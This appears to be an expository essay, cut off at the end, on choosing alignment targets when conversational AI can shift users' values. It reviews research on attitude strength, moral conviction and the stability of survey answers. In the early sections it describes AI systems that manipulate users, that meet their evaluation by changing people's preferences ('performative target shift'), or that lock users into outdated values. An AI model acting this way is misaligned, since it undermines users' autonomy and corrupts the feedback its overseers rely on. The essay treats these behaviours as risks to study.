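# Which human values are robust enough to serve as alignment targets when AI can persuade

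## Why persuasion is a problem for aligning AI with human values

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. In much of this work, developers collect people's ratings, comparisons and survey answers, then train or instruct a system to fit them. This works only to the extent that the answers are independent of the system, but conversational AI can change how people answer next time.

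Suppose a city surveys residents before using an AI assistant to help draft its public-safety plans. One resident, Ana, says that personal freedom matters more to her than security, and she opposes face-recognition cameras in the railway stations. Over the next week, she has several long conversations with a chatbot about crime on the trains. When the city repeats the survey, she puts security ahead of freedom and supports the cameras. It is unclear which of her two answers the assistant should follow.

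The case for using her newer answer is obvious, since people may change their minds and the city wants to know what she thinks now. But if the chatbot gave her a slanted picture, using that answer gives whoever configured the chatbot some influence over city policy. Going back to the older answer would disregard anything she learned during the week. The choice depends on how her answer changed, so a rule based only on dates can't settle it.

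### Targets and elicitation

An *alignment target* is whatever an AI system ought to serve or conform to, such as one person's stated preferences or a society's values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that nobody can test whether a system is aligned without first specifying the target. It adopts the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can conflict. For example, Ana may instruct the assistant to leave cameras out of the plan and still have an interest in whatever reduces robberies.

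An AI system may also change the values it is meant to align with. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for when a system's actions influence the preferences and values by which people later judge it. Such a system can score well either by doing what people want or by getting them to want what it already does.

*Elicitation* is any procedure for finding out what people value, such as a survey, a choice task or an interview. Different procedures can give different results for the same people. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people text a chatbot for a month and then compared an AI's guesses about their values with their answers to a 57-item questionnaire. The guesses matched the answers moderately well overall, but the AI overestimated how much the participants cared about independence and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. The sample is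 tiny, but an assistant that relied on the chats would have acted on somewhat different values from those the participants reported in the questionnaire.

### Attitudes, preferences and values

Ana's opposition to the cameras is an *attitude*, an overall positive or negative evaluation of a particular thing, policy or act. If the city asks her to choose between cameras and extra station staff, her ranking of one above the other is a *preference*. Freedom and security are *values*, broad goals or standards that she uses across many situations. Her *value priorities* are the relative importance she gives these values at a given moment.

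*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a thin concept because it records that one option ranks above another but not why. Ana might prefer staff to security cameras because she dislikes surveillance, while her neighbour might share the preference because he thinks cameras fail in poor light. A camera that works in poor light would change his mind but not hers. The paper proposes modelling a decision in stages, in which a person evaluates the options by each relevant value, weighs those evaluations against one another where possible, and then decides. This model helps identify what a persuader has changed. A chatbot that convinces Ana that cameras halve the number of robberies can reverse her attitude without changing her values, so a study needs more than a change in attitude to show that someone's values have changed.

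Researchers' most widely used theory of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He distinguishes ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, express similar motives and are easy to pursue together, while opposite values conflict. Self-direction and stimulation are opposite security, conformity and tradition, and power and achievement are opposite benevolence and universalism. Hedonism shares something with both stimulation and achievement. Samples from 67 nations support this structure, although individuals differ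 a great deal in which values they put first.

Values help predict people's attitudes but do not determine them. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people completed a values scale and said whether they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz reports that people who gave higher priority to universalism and hedonism tended to agree, while those who gave higher priority to conformity and tradition tended to disagree.

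The circle also gives a rough check on whether a reported change in values is real. *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023) reports that, in studies of value change, when one value gains importance, its neighbours tend to gain too, while its opposites lose. If Ana's priorities really moved towards security, her scores for tradition and conformity should also have risen a little, and her score for self-direction should have fallen. A jump on one item alone looks more like random error in her answers. But even a change that fits the circle doesn't show whether it came from her own thinking or from someone else's campaign.

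### Four ways an answer can change

Part of any difference between a person's two answers to the same question is noise, because people hesitate between neighbouring points on a scale or misread an item. Suppose this random error has a standard deviation of 10 points on a 0–100 scale. If the errors are independent, the difference between two answers from someone whose view never changed has a standard deviation of about 14 points (10 times the square root of 2). If the errors also follow a bell curve, about one in three such people will appear to have shifted by more than 14 points. Averaging over thousands of people removes most of this noise, but a system that adapts to a single user can't do that.

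The form of a question also affects the preferences people express. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review experiments in which people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although both figures give the same information. People's preferences also differ depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or name a price. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention. On that view, people sometimes have no settled preference until someone asks, so some of the apparent noise in their answers is not error around a settled preference.

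Slow drift has other causes, such as ageing, a new job and migration. According to Schwartz, people give more importance to values their circumstances let them attain and less to values their circumstances block. Power and security are exceptions, because hardship makes people care about them more. A week is too short for Ana's values to drift much this way, but drift becomes a serious worry if the city acts on her answer for ten years.

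Ana may instead have reasoned her way to the new answer. Perhaps she looked up the crime figures, thought about a friend who no longer travels at night, and decided that she had given security too little weight. When a person has only corrected a mistake or thought harder, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI can partly solve the problem by serving the preferences the person would have if better informed. They see no comparable solution for a change that leaves a person no better informed, such as when someone takes up a new way of life and comes to care about different things.

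Finally, someone else may have induced the change, even without planning to. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models assistants that influence their users simply by acting on a stored picture of the user's values and interacting with them persuasively. Its equations include a separate term for the AI's influence, alongside random exploration, social influence and learning from the environment.

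Experiments can separate change caused by an AI from noise and drift, at least for groups. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their belief on a 0–100 scale. Some then talked with a Google model for at least five turns, while others read static information cards, and everyone gave a final answer. The cards and the model both favoured one side, so the comparison shows what conversation adds to one-sided information. Overall, the model changed beliefs and behaviour, by amounts that varied by topic and country. But a difference between groups does not identify which individuals changed because of the chatbot, since no one can observe how the same person would have answered after reading the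 cards instead.

### Persuasion by reasons and manipulation

Reasoned change and induced change overlap, because a chatbot can induce a change by offering good reasons that the listener weighs for herself. Akbulut and colleagues use *persuasion* for any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, and divide it by method. Rational persuasion has transparent goals, relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person free to reflect. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts.

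Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, draws a similar line in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The document permits evidence, demonstrations, well-reasoned arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It forbids bribery and techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It also tells Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because a system talking with so many people at once could have an outsized effect on society, a concern that applies to honest persuasion too.

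The line is hard to apply because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Read strictly, this definition covers subliminal advertising but misses nagging and guilt trips, which the victim notices. A looser reading counts graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. Others define manipulation as trickery, which covers Iago's treatment of Othello but also misses nagging. A third group treats it as pressure short of coercion, though most of them claim only that some manipulation works this way. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what they have in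 common.

Suppose the chatbot told Ana only true stories about robberies, and picked the most vivid ones. It would pass a test for false statements. Someone who thinks of manipulation as hidden influence would object if Ana didn't know the stories had been selected. On one version of the trickery view, the chatbot would be at fault for getting her to focus too much on something that matters little to her choice.

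Two surveys a week apart, however carefully designed, can measure how much a person's views shifted but not whether honest argument or manipulation caused the shift. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because either can change a belief. They also found that how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how successful it was at persuading people.

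### Robust values, and a proposal for finding them

*Stability* is how little an attitude or value changes over time when nobody tries to change it, and *resistance* is how little it changes when directly challenged. A value is *robust* if it is both stable and resistant, and someone has measured how much. A value can have one of these qualities without the other. Steinert reports that the psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson suggested that values resemble truisms because people rarely question them. A value that nobody has ever challenged may look stable for decades and then change at the first serious argument. A person may also win every debate about the importance of adventure, then care less about it after having children.

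A robust value can still be wrong, since people can hold a prejudice all their lives and defend it against every challenge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to preferences that have adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and these can be very firm. An AI assistant can also produce the stability that a survey later records. Tomašev and colleagues model what they call value lock-in, in which an assistant with an outdated picture of its user pulls the user back towards old values. User and assistant stay in close agreement, which keeps trust and usage high, but neither keeps up with a changing world. A robust value may therefore be a bad target, and a fragile one may deserve protection, as when somebody has just begun to doubt the beliefs of a repressive upbringing. Deciding which changes in values to respect requires a separate test of legitimacy.

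Robustness offers only some assurance that a system's target will not change before the next measurement, whether through the system's influence or for other reasons. Psychologists already study something similar, called *attitude strength*, which is the degree to which an attitude lasts, resists challenge and guides thought and action. They measure it partly by asking people how certain they are, how much they care, and whether they see the matter as one of fundamental right and wrong. The proposal is to ask such questions about every elicited value and use the answers to help decide how much weight to give it. If Ana had said in the first survey that she was unsure about cameras but deeply certain about personal freedom, the city could treat her new view of cameras as unremarkable and her new value priorities as a reason to ask again before acting.

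Kanwal and Tran provide some initial support for this. They report that making a choice changes people's later preferences most often when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. But choosing between two options is a much milder pressure than a week of argument with a fluent chatbot, and a measure that works for attitudes towards particular policies may not work for broad values. The measure also relies on self-report, so if the chatbot can make Ana surer of her answer as well as change it, the second survey will show a strong conviction that is only a few days old.

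## What makes an attitude strong, and how strength is measured

In the late 1950s, researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. Philip Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 expected by chance. He estimated from congressional votes that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have done the same.

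Answers four years apart also agreed about as well as answers two years apart, although more people should have changed their minds over the longer gap. Converse concluded that many respondents had no attitude to change and produced an answer only because they were asked. He called such answers *non-attitudes*. In the most extreme version of his model, a person either holds a fixed view or picks a side at random. If a share *s* of the public holds a fixed view and everyone else repeats their earlier answer half the time, the share answering consistently is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting that equal to 13 in 20 gives *s* = 0.3, so seven people in ten would have had no view. But the same pattern could arise if most people have real views and vague questions record them badly, in which case the share with real views is higher than 0.3.

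*Belief systems today* (Kinder, 2006) suggests that researchers should pay at least as much attention to attitudes people hold with conviction as to those they don't. Research on attitude strength does this. The psychologists Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty gave the field its standard definition in 1995. They defined strong attitudes by their *durability*, meaning that they last and resist challenge, and their *impact*, meaning that they guide thought and action. Weak attitudes also cause problems for surveys. *Cognitive style, attitude importance and response quality* (Roberts, 2017), a proposal for survey questions, notes that they are less coherent, shift more easily and depend more on how a question is worded. It points to Lauren Howe and Krosnick's 2017 review of the field.

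By this definition, nobody can observe how durable an attitude is just by asking about it. They have to wait to see whether it lasts, or try to change it. The properties that questionnaires record, such as certainty and importance, only predict strength. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in the handbook review *Attitudes*, warn against treating them as strength itself. If Ana says she is certain about the station cameras, the city can use her answer to predict how her attitude will behave, but the prediction may be wrong.

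The table applies the usual kinds of question to her case.

| Dimension | What it records | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty (clarity) | How sure she is of what her attitude is | How certain are you that you know your real view of the cameras? |
| Certainty (correctness) | How sure she is that the attitude is right | How certain are you that yours is the right view to hold? |
| Importance | How much she cares | How much do you personally care about this issue? |
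| Moral conviction | How far she sees the attitude as a matter of right and wrong | How far does your view reflect your core moral beliefs? |
| Ambivalence | Conflict between favourable and unfavourable reactions | How torn do you feel about the cameras? |
| Knowledge | What she knows, or thinks she knows | How well informed are you about the cameras? |
| Extremity | Distance from neutral | No separate question: on a 1–9 scale from against to in favour, the distance from 5 |
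| Centrality | Links to her other beliefs and her sense of self | How much does your view say about who you are? |

### Two kinds of certainty

*Unpacking attitude certainty* (Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker, 2007) separates clarity from correctness because they have different causes. Stating the same attitude several times makes people surer of what they think (clarity) but no surer that they are right (correctness). Learning that others agree mainly makes them surer that they are right. In one experiment, undergraduates gave their view of a new university policy and were then told, whatever their view, that either most or very few of their fellow students shared it. Those told that most students agreed felt more certain, especially that their view was correct.

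Ana could know exactly where she stands on cameras and still grant that a reasonable person might support them. *Attitude Certainty and Conflict Style* reports four studies of disagreement that linked correctness, the sense that one's view is right, to sending an opponent competitive messages. The studies did not find this link for clarity, the sense of knowing what one's view is.

Certainty should protect an attitude because people who feel sure see little need to reconsider the question, and they do tend to process new information less carefully. Resisting persuasion can also make people more certain. Tormala and Petty had students argue against a message, telling some that its arguments were strong and others that they were weak, although everyone read the same text. Nobody's attitude changed, but those who believed they had resisted a strong message became more certain of their original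 view.

Tormala and Rucker report that people who try to find fault with a message and fail also tend to become more certain of the attitude they have just adopted. They seem to reason that if they couldn't refute the message, it must be right. A chatbot that wins an argument with Ana could make her sure of her new view in this way.

### How the other dimensions are supposed to work

People care about an issue when they connect it with their own interests, their values or a group they belong to. Caring leads them to seek out information and think harder about the issue, and the knowledge they gain accounts for part of their attitude's strength. But an issue can quickly become more important to people. In one experiment, people who imagined themselves in a car accident and drew the scene rated traffic safety as more important than did people who imagined and drew a bad holiday. A few vivid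 stories about robberies might likewise make station security seem more important.

People who can recall more information about a topic are harder to persuade, presumably because knowledge supplies counterarguments. But how much people know has only a low correlation with how much they think they know. People feel more knowledgeable when they have access to the internet, or when they have just learned less about something similar. For example, shoppers who read three arguments for a new department store felt better informed about it if they had just read one argument for another store rather than six. Survey questions about how well informed people are measure this feeling, which also predicts resistance to some kinds of change, though for different reasons.

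The extremity of an attitude is usually a good guide to how well it resists persuasion, with some odd exceptions. The psychologist John Bassili asked people for their views on employment quotas, pornography laws and hate speech, raised an objection to each view, and asked whether it made a difference. People with more extreme views were swayed less. One exception is that people who have made a difficult choice between two options often talk themselves into great enthusiasm for the one they picked, and Tormala and Rucker report that even slight criticism can then deflate it.

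Ambivalence weakens an attitude, because a persuader only has to bring forward reasons the person already accepts. An ordinary for-or-against scale misses it, since a person who doesn't care and a person who is torn may both tick the midpoint. Researchers therefore ask separately how favourable (*P*) and how unfavourable (*N*) someone's reactions are. One common formula for ambivalence is (*P* + *N*)/2 − |*P* − *N*|. Someone with *P* = 4 and *N* = 4 scores 4, someone with 0 on both scores 0, and someone with *P* = 4 and *N* = 1 scores −0.5.

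The formula only modestly matches how conflicted people feel. In one experiment, participants read about a person with 12 traits, and the mix varied across 13 conditions from all good to all bad. The formula predicts the most conflict at six good and six bad traits, but participants felt most torn at seven good and five bad.

The idea of centrality goes back to Converse, who expected a belief's stability to depend on its place in a person's wider system of beliefs. His data supported this. Party loyalty was far more stable than any opinion about policy, which he found ironic because parties supposedly exist to bring policies about. Some of the most stable policy opinions concerned questions with an obvious bearing on Black Americans, which Converse attributed to people's settled feelings about a visible group. Answers were least stable on how government and private business should divide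 responsibility for housing and utilities, perhaps the most classically ideological question.

Links to other beliefs can also make an attitude vulnerable. *Values and attitude certainty* (2022) describes values as structural support for the attitudes attached to them, but it also cites experiments in which lowering people's confidence in a value reduced their support for a related policy. If Ana opposes cameras because she believes in personal freedom, an argument against that belief may weaken her opposition even when arguments about cameras don't.

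### Why one strength score misleads

Averaging all these answers into one number is hard to justify, because the dimensions don't seem to measure a single underlying quantity. Factor analysis tests whether one hidden variable can account for the correlations among a set of measures. For attitude strength it cannot, according to the studies that Tormala and Rucker review, including work by Krosnick and colleagues in 1993 and by Penny Visser, George Bizer and Krosnick in 2006. The correlations are positive but mostly modest, and extremity and knowledge barely correlate at all.

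Experiments also suggest that certainty and ambivalence are different quantities, because researchers have raised people's certainty without affecting their ambivalence.

Averaging certainty and importance can give very different attitudes the same score. A man might be completely certain that he dislikes liquorice but not care about it. A nurse might care more about assisted dying than about any other public question but be unable to decide what she thinks. On five-point scales, he might score 5 for certainty and 1 for importance, and she might score 1 and 5, so both would average 3. Yet a persuader would need quite different methods for each, and a city that wanted to respect their views would have quite different reasons for caution.

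Weighting each dimension differently would not solve the problem, because the effect of one dimension can reverse with the level of another. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) reports three experiments on whether certainty always makes an attitude harder to change or instead amplifies whatever effect the attitude already has. In one, participants read about a department store. The researchers varied how mixed the information was and, separately, how certain participants felt, then tried to change their minds. The more certain participants resisted better when the information was consistent but gave way more when it was mixed.

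A weighted sum cannot reproduce that result, because it gives each extra point of certainty the same effect on everyone, whereas in the experiment ambivalence determined whether the effect was positive or negative. Similar results appear outside department stores, and for importance as well as certainty. In an earlier survey experiment on question wording, people with mixed feelings gave less stable answers when they considered the issue important. Later studies found that certainty makes ambivalent attitudes *less* persistent. A city should therefore find out whether Ana has mixed feelings about the cameras before it treats her certainty as reassuring.

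### Is moral conviction more than a strong attitude?

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measure moral conviction by asking people about a particular attitude they hold. *Moral and religious convictions* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2018) gives the two standard questions: how far the attitude is "a reflection of your core moral beliefs and convictions", and how far it is "connected to your beliefs about fundamental right and wrong". The five possible answers are *not at all*, *slightly*, *moderately*, *much* and *very much*.

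Respondents to these items decide for themselves whether an issue is moral, because no issue is moral for everyone. Abortion, for example, drew little protest in the United States for much of the nineteenth century, when providers advertised openly, and Americans today still differ in how far they see it as a moral issue. Two residents can oppose the station cameras equally firmly, one because he thinks surveillance is wrong and the other because she thinks the city should spend the money on lighting instead.

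Skitka argues that moral convictions differ in kind from other attitudes, a position Skitka (2021) calls a domain theory of attitudes. Novak and Skitka (2025), in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, illustrate it with marijuana. One person wants it legal because he enjoys it, which is a preference, and he can stay friends with people who disagree. Another supports legalisation because most states around hers have done it, which is a convention. A third sees the question as one of right and wrong, and to her the answer is a fact about the world, as plain as 2 + 2 = 4. Skitka's case is that moral convictions feel objective in this way, come with stronger emotion, and don't depend on what authorities or groups say.

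The evidence for independence is the most concrete. In one experiment, students reported whether they supported torturing suspected terrorists during interrogation, and how far their view was a moral conviction. At least a day later, they joined an online discussion in which they had to answer last, after every other "student" had taken a different position from theirs. Those with stronger moral convictions conformed less, even after the researchers controlled for other measures of attitude strength.

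A study of attitudes toward physician-assisted suicide measured moral and religious conviction separately and found that they correlated at only 0.32. When the Supreme Court upheld Oregon's law permitting the practice, people with strong moral convictions changed their opinion of the Court according to whether they agreed with the ruling. Strong religious conviction had no such effect, even though the people who held it uniformly opposed the decision. Luttrell and Togans (2021) treat moral conviction as a predictor of which attitudes last.

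It is less clear that these results require a separate kind of attitude. *Fired Up by Morality* raises the possibility that moral conviction produces its effects only because it is one more form of strength. The paper looks for a distinctive bodily response in a laboratory experiment that recorded physiological arousal alongside self-reported conviction, and its title describes a "unique" response. Arousal would support the claim about emotion, but nonmoral subjects such as football can also cause arousal, so arousal alone would not show that moral conviction is a separate kind of attitude. In the conformity study, the questionnaires measure certainty and importance imperfectly, so adjusting for them removes only part of their influence, and the rest may show up as an effect of moral conviction.

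Two further findings suggest that moral attitudes are not safe from persuasion. Andrew Luttrell and colleagues gave people false feedback that one of their attitudes was based on either morality or tradition. Attitudes labelled moral predicted people's intentions better, although nothing else about them had changed. A person's moral conviction score can therefore reflect what they were recently told about themselves. In another experiment, Luttrell and other colleagues found that people who saw recycling in moral terms were persuaded more by moral arguments against it than by practical ones.

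Measuring moral conviction therefore seems to provide information that measures of certainty and importance do not, whether or not moral conviction is a separate kind of attitude. It should protect an attitude best against a persuader who appeals to experts or majority opinion, and least against one who has worked out the listener's moral outlook and argues from it.

### Asking people and timing them

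All the questions in the table except the one for extremity ask people to describe their own attitudes. Researchers can measure some properties without these descriptions, by counting the facts a person can recall or timing how fast they answer. A quick answer indicates that the attitude is *accessible*, meaning that the thing and the person's evaluation of it are strongly linked in memory. Accessible attitudes tend to last longer and resist attack better.

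Bassili argued that such direct measures predict resistance better than people's impressions of their own attitudes do. Later evidence is more favorable to self-report. A review, *Attitude Strength* (2023), concludes that researchers can measure every strength property either directly or by self-report, and that both methods are useful. This fits findings that actual and perceived knowledge correlate weakly and that each has some predictive value.

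Response time is also an imperfect measure of strength, because practice alone makes people faster. In a 1982 experiment, participants rated a set of puzzles. Those who then copied their ratings onto two more forms later responded more quickly, though they had learned nothing new about the puzzles. Other researchers found that people who reported an attitude six times instead of once became faster and then more certain. Later work found that this gain in certainty was mostly in clarity.

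Regularly asking a user to confirm a preference could be enough for an assistant to make the user answer faster and feel surer that they know their own mind, which are both signs of a strong attitude. Comparing response speed with self-report would not reveal this effect, because repetition increases both.

### From attitudes to values

Nearly all this work concerns attitudes to particular things, such as a policy, a shop or a recycling scheme. Some of the measures don't make sense for values. The city can ask Ana whether she supports cameras and, separately, how much she cares about them. But asking how much she values freedom is already asking how much she cares about it, so importance can't also serve as an independent sign of how firmly she holds the value. If a chatbot persuades Ana that security matters more, she will report valuing it more, and any measure of strength based on importance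 will rise too.

Most people also rate most widely shared values highly. In a pretest for *Values and attitude certainty*, 182 people rated equality, social justice and broadmindedness on a scale from 1 to 7. The combined average was 5.75, with a standard deviation of 0.83, so the ratings do little to distinguish firm supporters from people who are just agreeing with something that sounds good. After the researchers adjusted for how highly each person rated values in general, the ratings still had a correlation of 0.25 with support for civil rights policies. How highly someone rates a value relative to other values is therefore informative even when almost everyone rates it highly.

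Extremity has the same ceiling problem as importance. Few people feel torn about whether security is good, but they do feel torn when it means giving up some freedom. The moral conviction items are nearly redundant for fairness, though they might help distinguish people who treat tradition as a duty from people who just enjoy it.

Certainty transfers better, particularly when the question concerns a ranking. The city could ask Ana how sure she is that she puts freedom before security (clarity), and how sure she is that this is the right order (correctness). In the first experiment of *Values and attitude certainty*, 190 students read an editorial against civil rights policies, and a computer then gave some of them invented scores for how far their thoughts about it rested on their important values. Students with a high score reported more clarity about their attitude than students who got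 no score, 6.36 against 5.59 on a nine-point scale. The paper concludes that a basis in values raises clarity but not correctness. However, correctness was higher by nearly as much, 5.57 against 4.92, and the difference only just missed statistical significance, so the evidence that values affect the two differently is weaker than the conclusion implies.

How general an attitude is also affects what it predicts. In a 1974 study of religion, Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen found that people's attitudes to being religious were poor predictors of whether they would do any one of 100 religious things, such as praying before meals, but predicted the total across all 100 very well. The strength of a broad value should likewise show across many decisions, so Ana can be firm about freedom and still give way on cameras. To learn whether the value itself has weakened, the city would also have to look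 at her views on phone tapping, identity cards and police searches.

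## What repeated surveys show about which values last

Researchers can test whether certainty, importance and moral conviction predict stability by asking the same people the same questions at two different times. If nobody tries to change their minds in between, any difference in their answers comes from noise or ordinary life.

### Attitudes with a moral basis

Luttrell and Togans did this in five studies covering 19 topics, from coffee to same-sex marriage. In all, 1,395 people answered twice, between two days and two months apart. The first four samples were students and the fifth was a more varied group of adults online. Participants gave their attitude and said how far it reflected their core moral beliefs, and the analysis fitted this equation:

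later attitude = *a* + *b* × earlier attitude + *c* × moral basis + *d* × (earlier attitude × moral basis)

The slope linking the earlier attitude to the later one is therefore *b* + *d* × moral basis. If *d* is positive, people's earlier answers predict their later ones more strongly when they see the attitude as moral.

Study 1 asked students about alcohol, and 454 of them answered again about two months later. The slope relating their first answers to their second was .83 for students one standard deviation above the average on moral basis and .67 for those one standard deviation below. If two students start two points apart on the seven-point scale, the equation predicts that they will end up 1.66 points apart when both have the higher level of moral basis and 1.34 points apart when both have the lower.

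The other studies showed the same pattern. The last three columns show how much moral basis, certainty and importance each steepened the slope when the researchers analyzed all their strength measures together. The studies used scales of different lengths, so these three columns are only roughly comparable across rows.

| Study | Topics | Average gap | Slope, more moral | Slope, less moral | Moral basis | Certainty | Importance |
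|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alcohol | 58 days | .83 | .67 | .03 (n.s.) | .01 (n.s.) | .01 (n.s.) |
| 2 | Five, including Barack Obama and coffee | 23 days | .80 | .72 | .03 | .04 | −.04 |
| 3 | Five, including gun control and gambling | 5 days | .74 | .65 | .02 | .03 | −.05 |
| 4 | Five, including Donald Trump and recycling | 18 days | .85 | .64 | .07 | .06 | −.01 (n.s.) |
| 5 | Affirmative action, marijuana, same-sex marriage | 30 days | .88 | .79 | .02 | .03 | not asked |

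(n.s. = not statistically significant)

Moral basis and certainty each predicted stability in four of the five studies, even after these controls. Importance did not predict greater stability in any of them. In Studies 2 and 3, among people who were equally certain, equally torn and so on, those who cared more about a topic gave *less* consistent answers. When the researchers tested importance without the other measures, this result disappeared in Study 3 but not in Study 2, so in Study 3 it may have come from putting several overlapping measures into one equation. In both studies, people who cared more were somewhat less likely to return for the second survey, which could have distorted the result. Even so, these data give the city no reason to treat Ana's saying that she cares about cameras as a sign that her view of them will last.

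The effect of moral basis is also small. With all five studies combined, the slopes were .85 and .73, and the interaction accounted for about 2% of the variation in later attitudes. Most attitudes were fairly stable anyway, with an average correlation of .75 between the two surveys. The effect varied by topic and was reversed for coffee and recycling, though the recycling estimate is unreliable because nearly everyone favoured it. The effect depended on whether the individual saw the topic as moral, and was no larger for topics that people in general considered moral.

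A steeper slope doesn't prove that people's real attitudes changed less. Moral attitudes may vary more from person to person, in which case random error obscures less of the difference between people and the slope rises. Two surveys aren't enough to rule this out.

### Repeating the same moral choice

Many AI projects elicit moral preferences by asking people to choose between two options, usually only once. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how consistent such choices are. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, including expected years of life gained, number of child dependents, past drinking and violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise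 them. The main analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated:

response stability = number of times the person chose their more frequent answer ÷ number of times they saw the pair

Someone who sees a pair of patients ten times and picks the same one eight times scores 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but random answers usually score higher because one patient tends to get more picks by chance. Over six showings, random answers would average about 0.66, meaning that 34% of them would differ from the person's more frequent answer. Participants departed from their more frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. On the least consistent pairs, that is more than half the rate expected from random answers.

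Difficulty explains part of this. The researchers estimated how much weight *w* each person gave each feature, using that person's answers to the other pairs. They defined the difficulty of choosing between patients A and B as −|Σ *w* × (A − B)|, summed over the features. A score of zero means the two patients rank equally under that person's weights, and more negative scores mean easier choices. Each one-unit rise in difficulty went with a drop of 0.043 in response stability. People who considered more features were also less consistent, as were people who took longer to answer.

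*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, had found a similar pattern in two smaller studies, of 19 and 52 people, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, people repeated their usual answer about 99% of the time. On pairs meant to be controversial, they did so 90–95% of the time in the smaller study and 86–88% in the larger one. The number of differences between the patients did not explain the lower consistency, since people still gave their usual answer 99% of the time on one pair that differed on all five features. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. When asked to confirm their choice on these pairs, they changed it less than 2% of the time.

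Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions across every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, while models of two different people agreed about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from the modelling, because agreement reached only 89% even for simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly. The gap between 80% and 89% is therefore a better guide to how inconsistent real people were than the gap between 80% and 100%.

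This inconsistency limits what an AI can learn from people's choices. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 people who were least consistent, both in their answers and in the models fitted to each session, with the 147 who were most consistent. Depending on the method, the error rate in predicting their choices was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the inconsistent group. Better training can't remove all of this gap, because a model can't predict from a pair of patients alone which one an inconsistent person will choose on a given day. But in three of four tests, the error rate for this group also rose with the number of questions since training. Constant random error would not cause that, so some of these people probably changed how they decided.

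Many of the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their choices don't show whether this change was an improvement. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, looked for signs that people had changed their minds for reasons. They asked 288 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether the agent in each of six dilemmas should kill one person to save five. The same people rated the same dilemmas again about a week later. The average correlation between the first and second ratings was .66. Between the two sessions, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% switched from "should" to "should not" or the reverse.

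A third round a week later suggested that few of these changes came from reflection. People who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again, with odds about three times as high for any change and five times as high for a reversal. Noise would produce this pattern, because someone who gives an odd answer in the second round and returns to their usual one in the third has changed twice, while someone who has found a good reason should usually keep the new answer. Only about 17% of the changes came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it.

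One dilemma can also have fewer changed ratings than another but a lower correlation between surveys. For a dilemma about an organ transplant, 30% of ratings changed, the lowest share for any dilemma, and the correlation was .61. For a dilemma about a baby, 51% changed and the correlation was .74. A correlation measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another, so it can be low when most people give nearly the same answer and few change it. A city that wants to know whether residents' answers have changed should look at both figures.

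### Using three surveys to separate noise from change

The correlation between people's answers in two surveys depends on both reliability and true stability. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. *True stability* is the correlation between their real positions on the two dates. If the measurement errors are random, the observed correlation equals reliability multiplied by true stability, so two surveys alone cannot separate them. A correlation of .70 could mean that nobody changed and the survey has a reliability of .70, or that the survey is perfectly reliable and many people changed.

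The sociologist David Heise published a solution in 1969 that uses three surveys. R Documentation's *heise*, the manual page for software that runs the method, lists its results as one figure for reliability and a stability figure for each pair of surveys. Write *R* for reliability, *s* for true stability and *r* for an observed correlation, with numbers for the surveys:

*r*₁₂ = *R* × *s*₁₂

*r*₂₃ = *R* × *s*₂₃

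*r*₁₃ = *R* × *s*₁₂ × *s*₂₃

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities and leaves *R* = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃.

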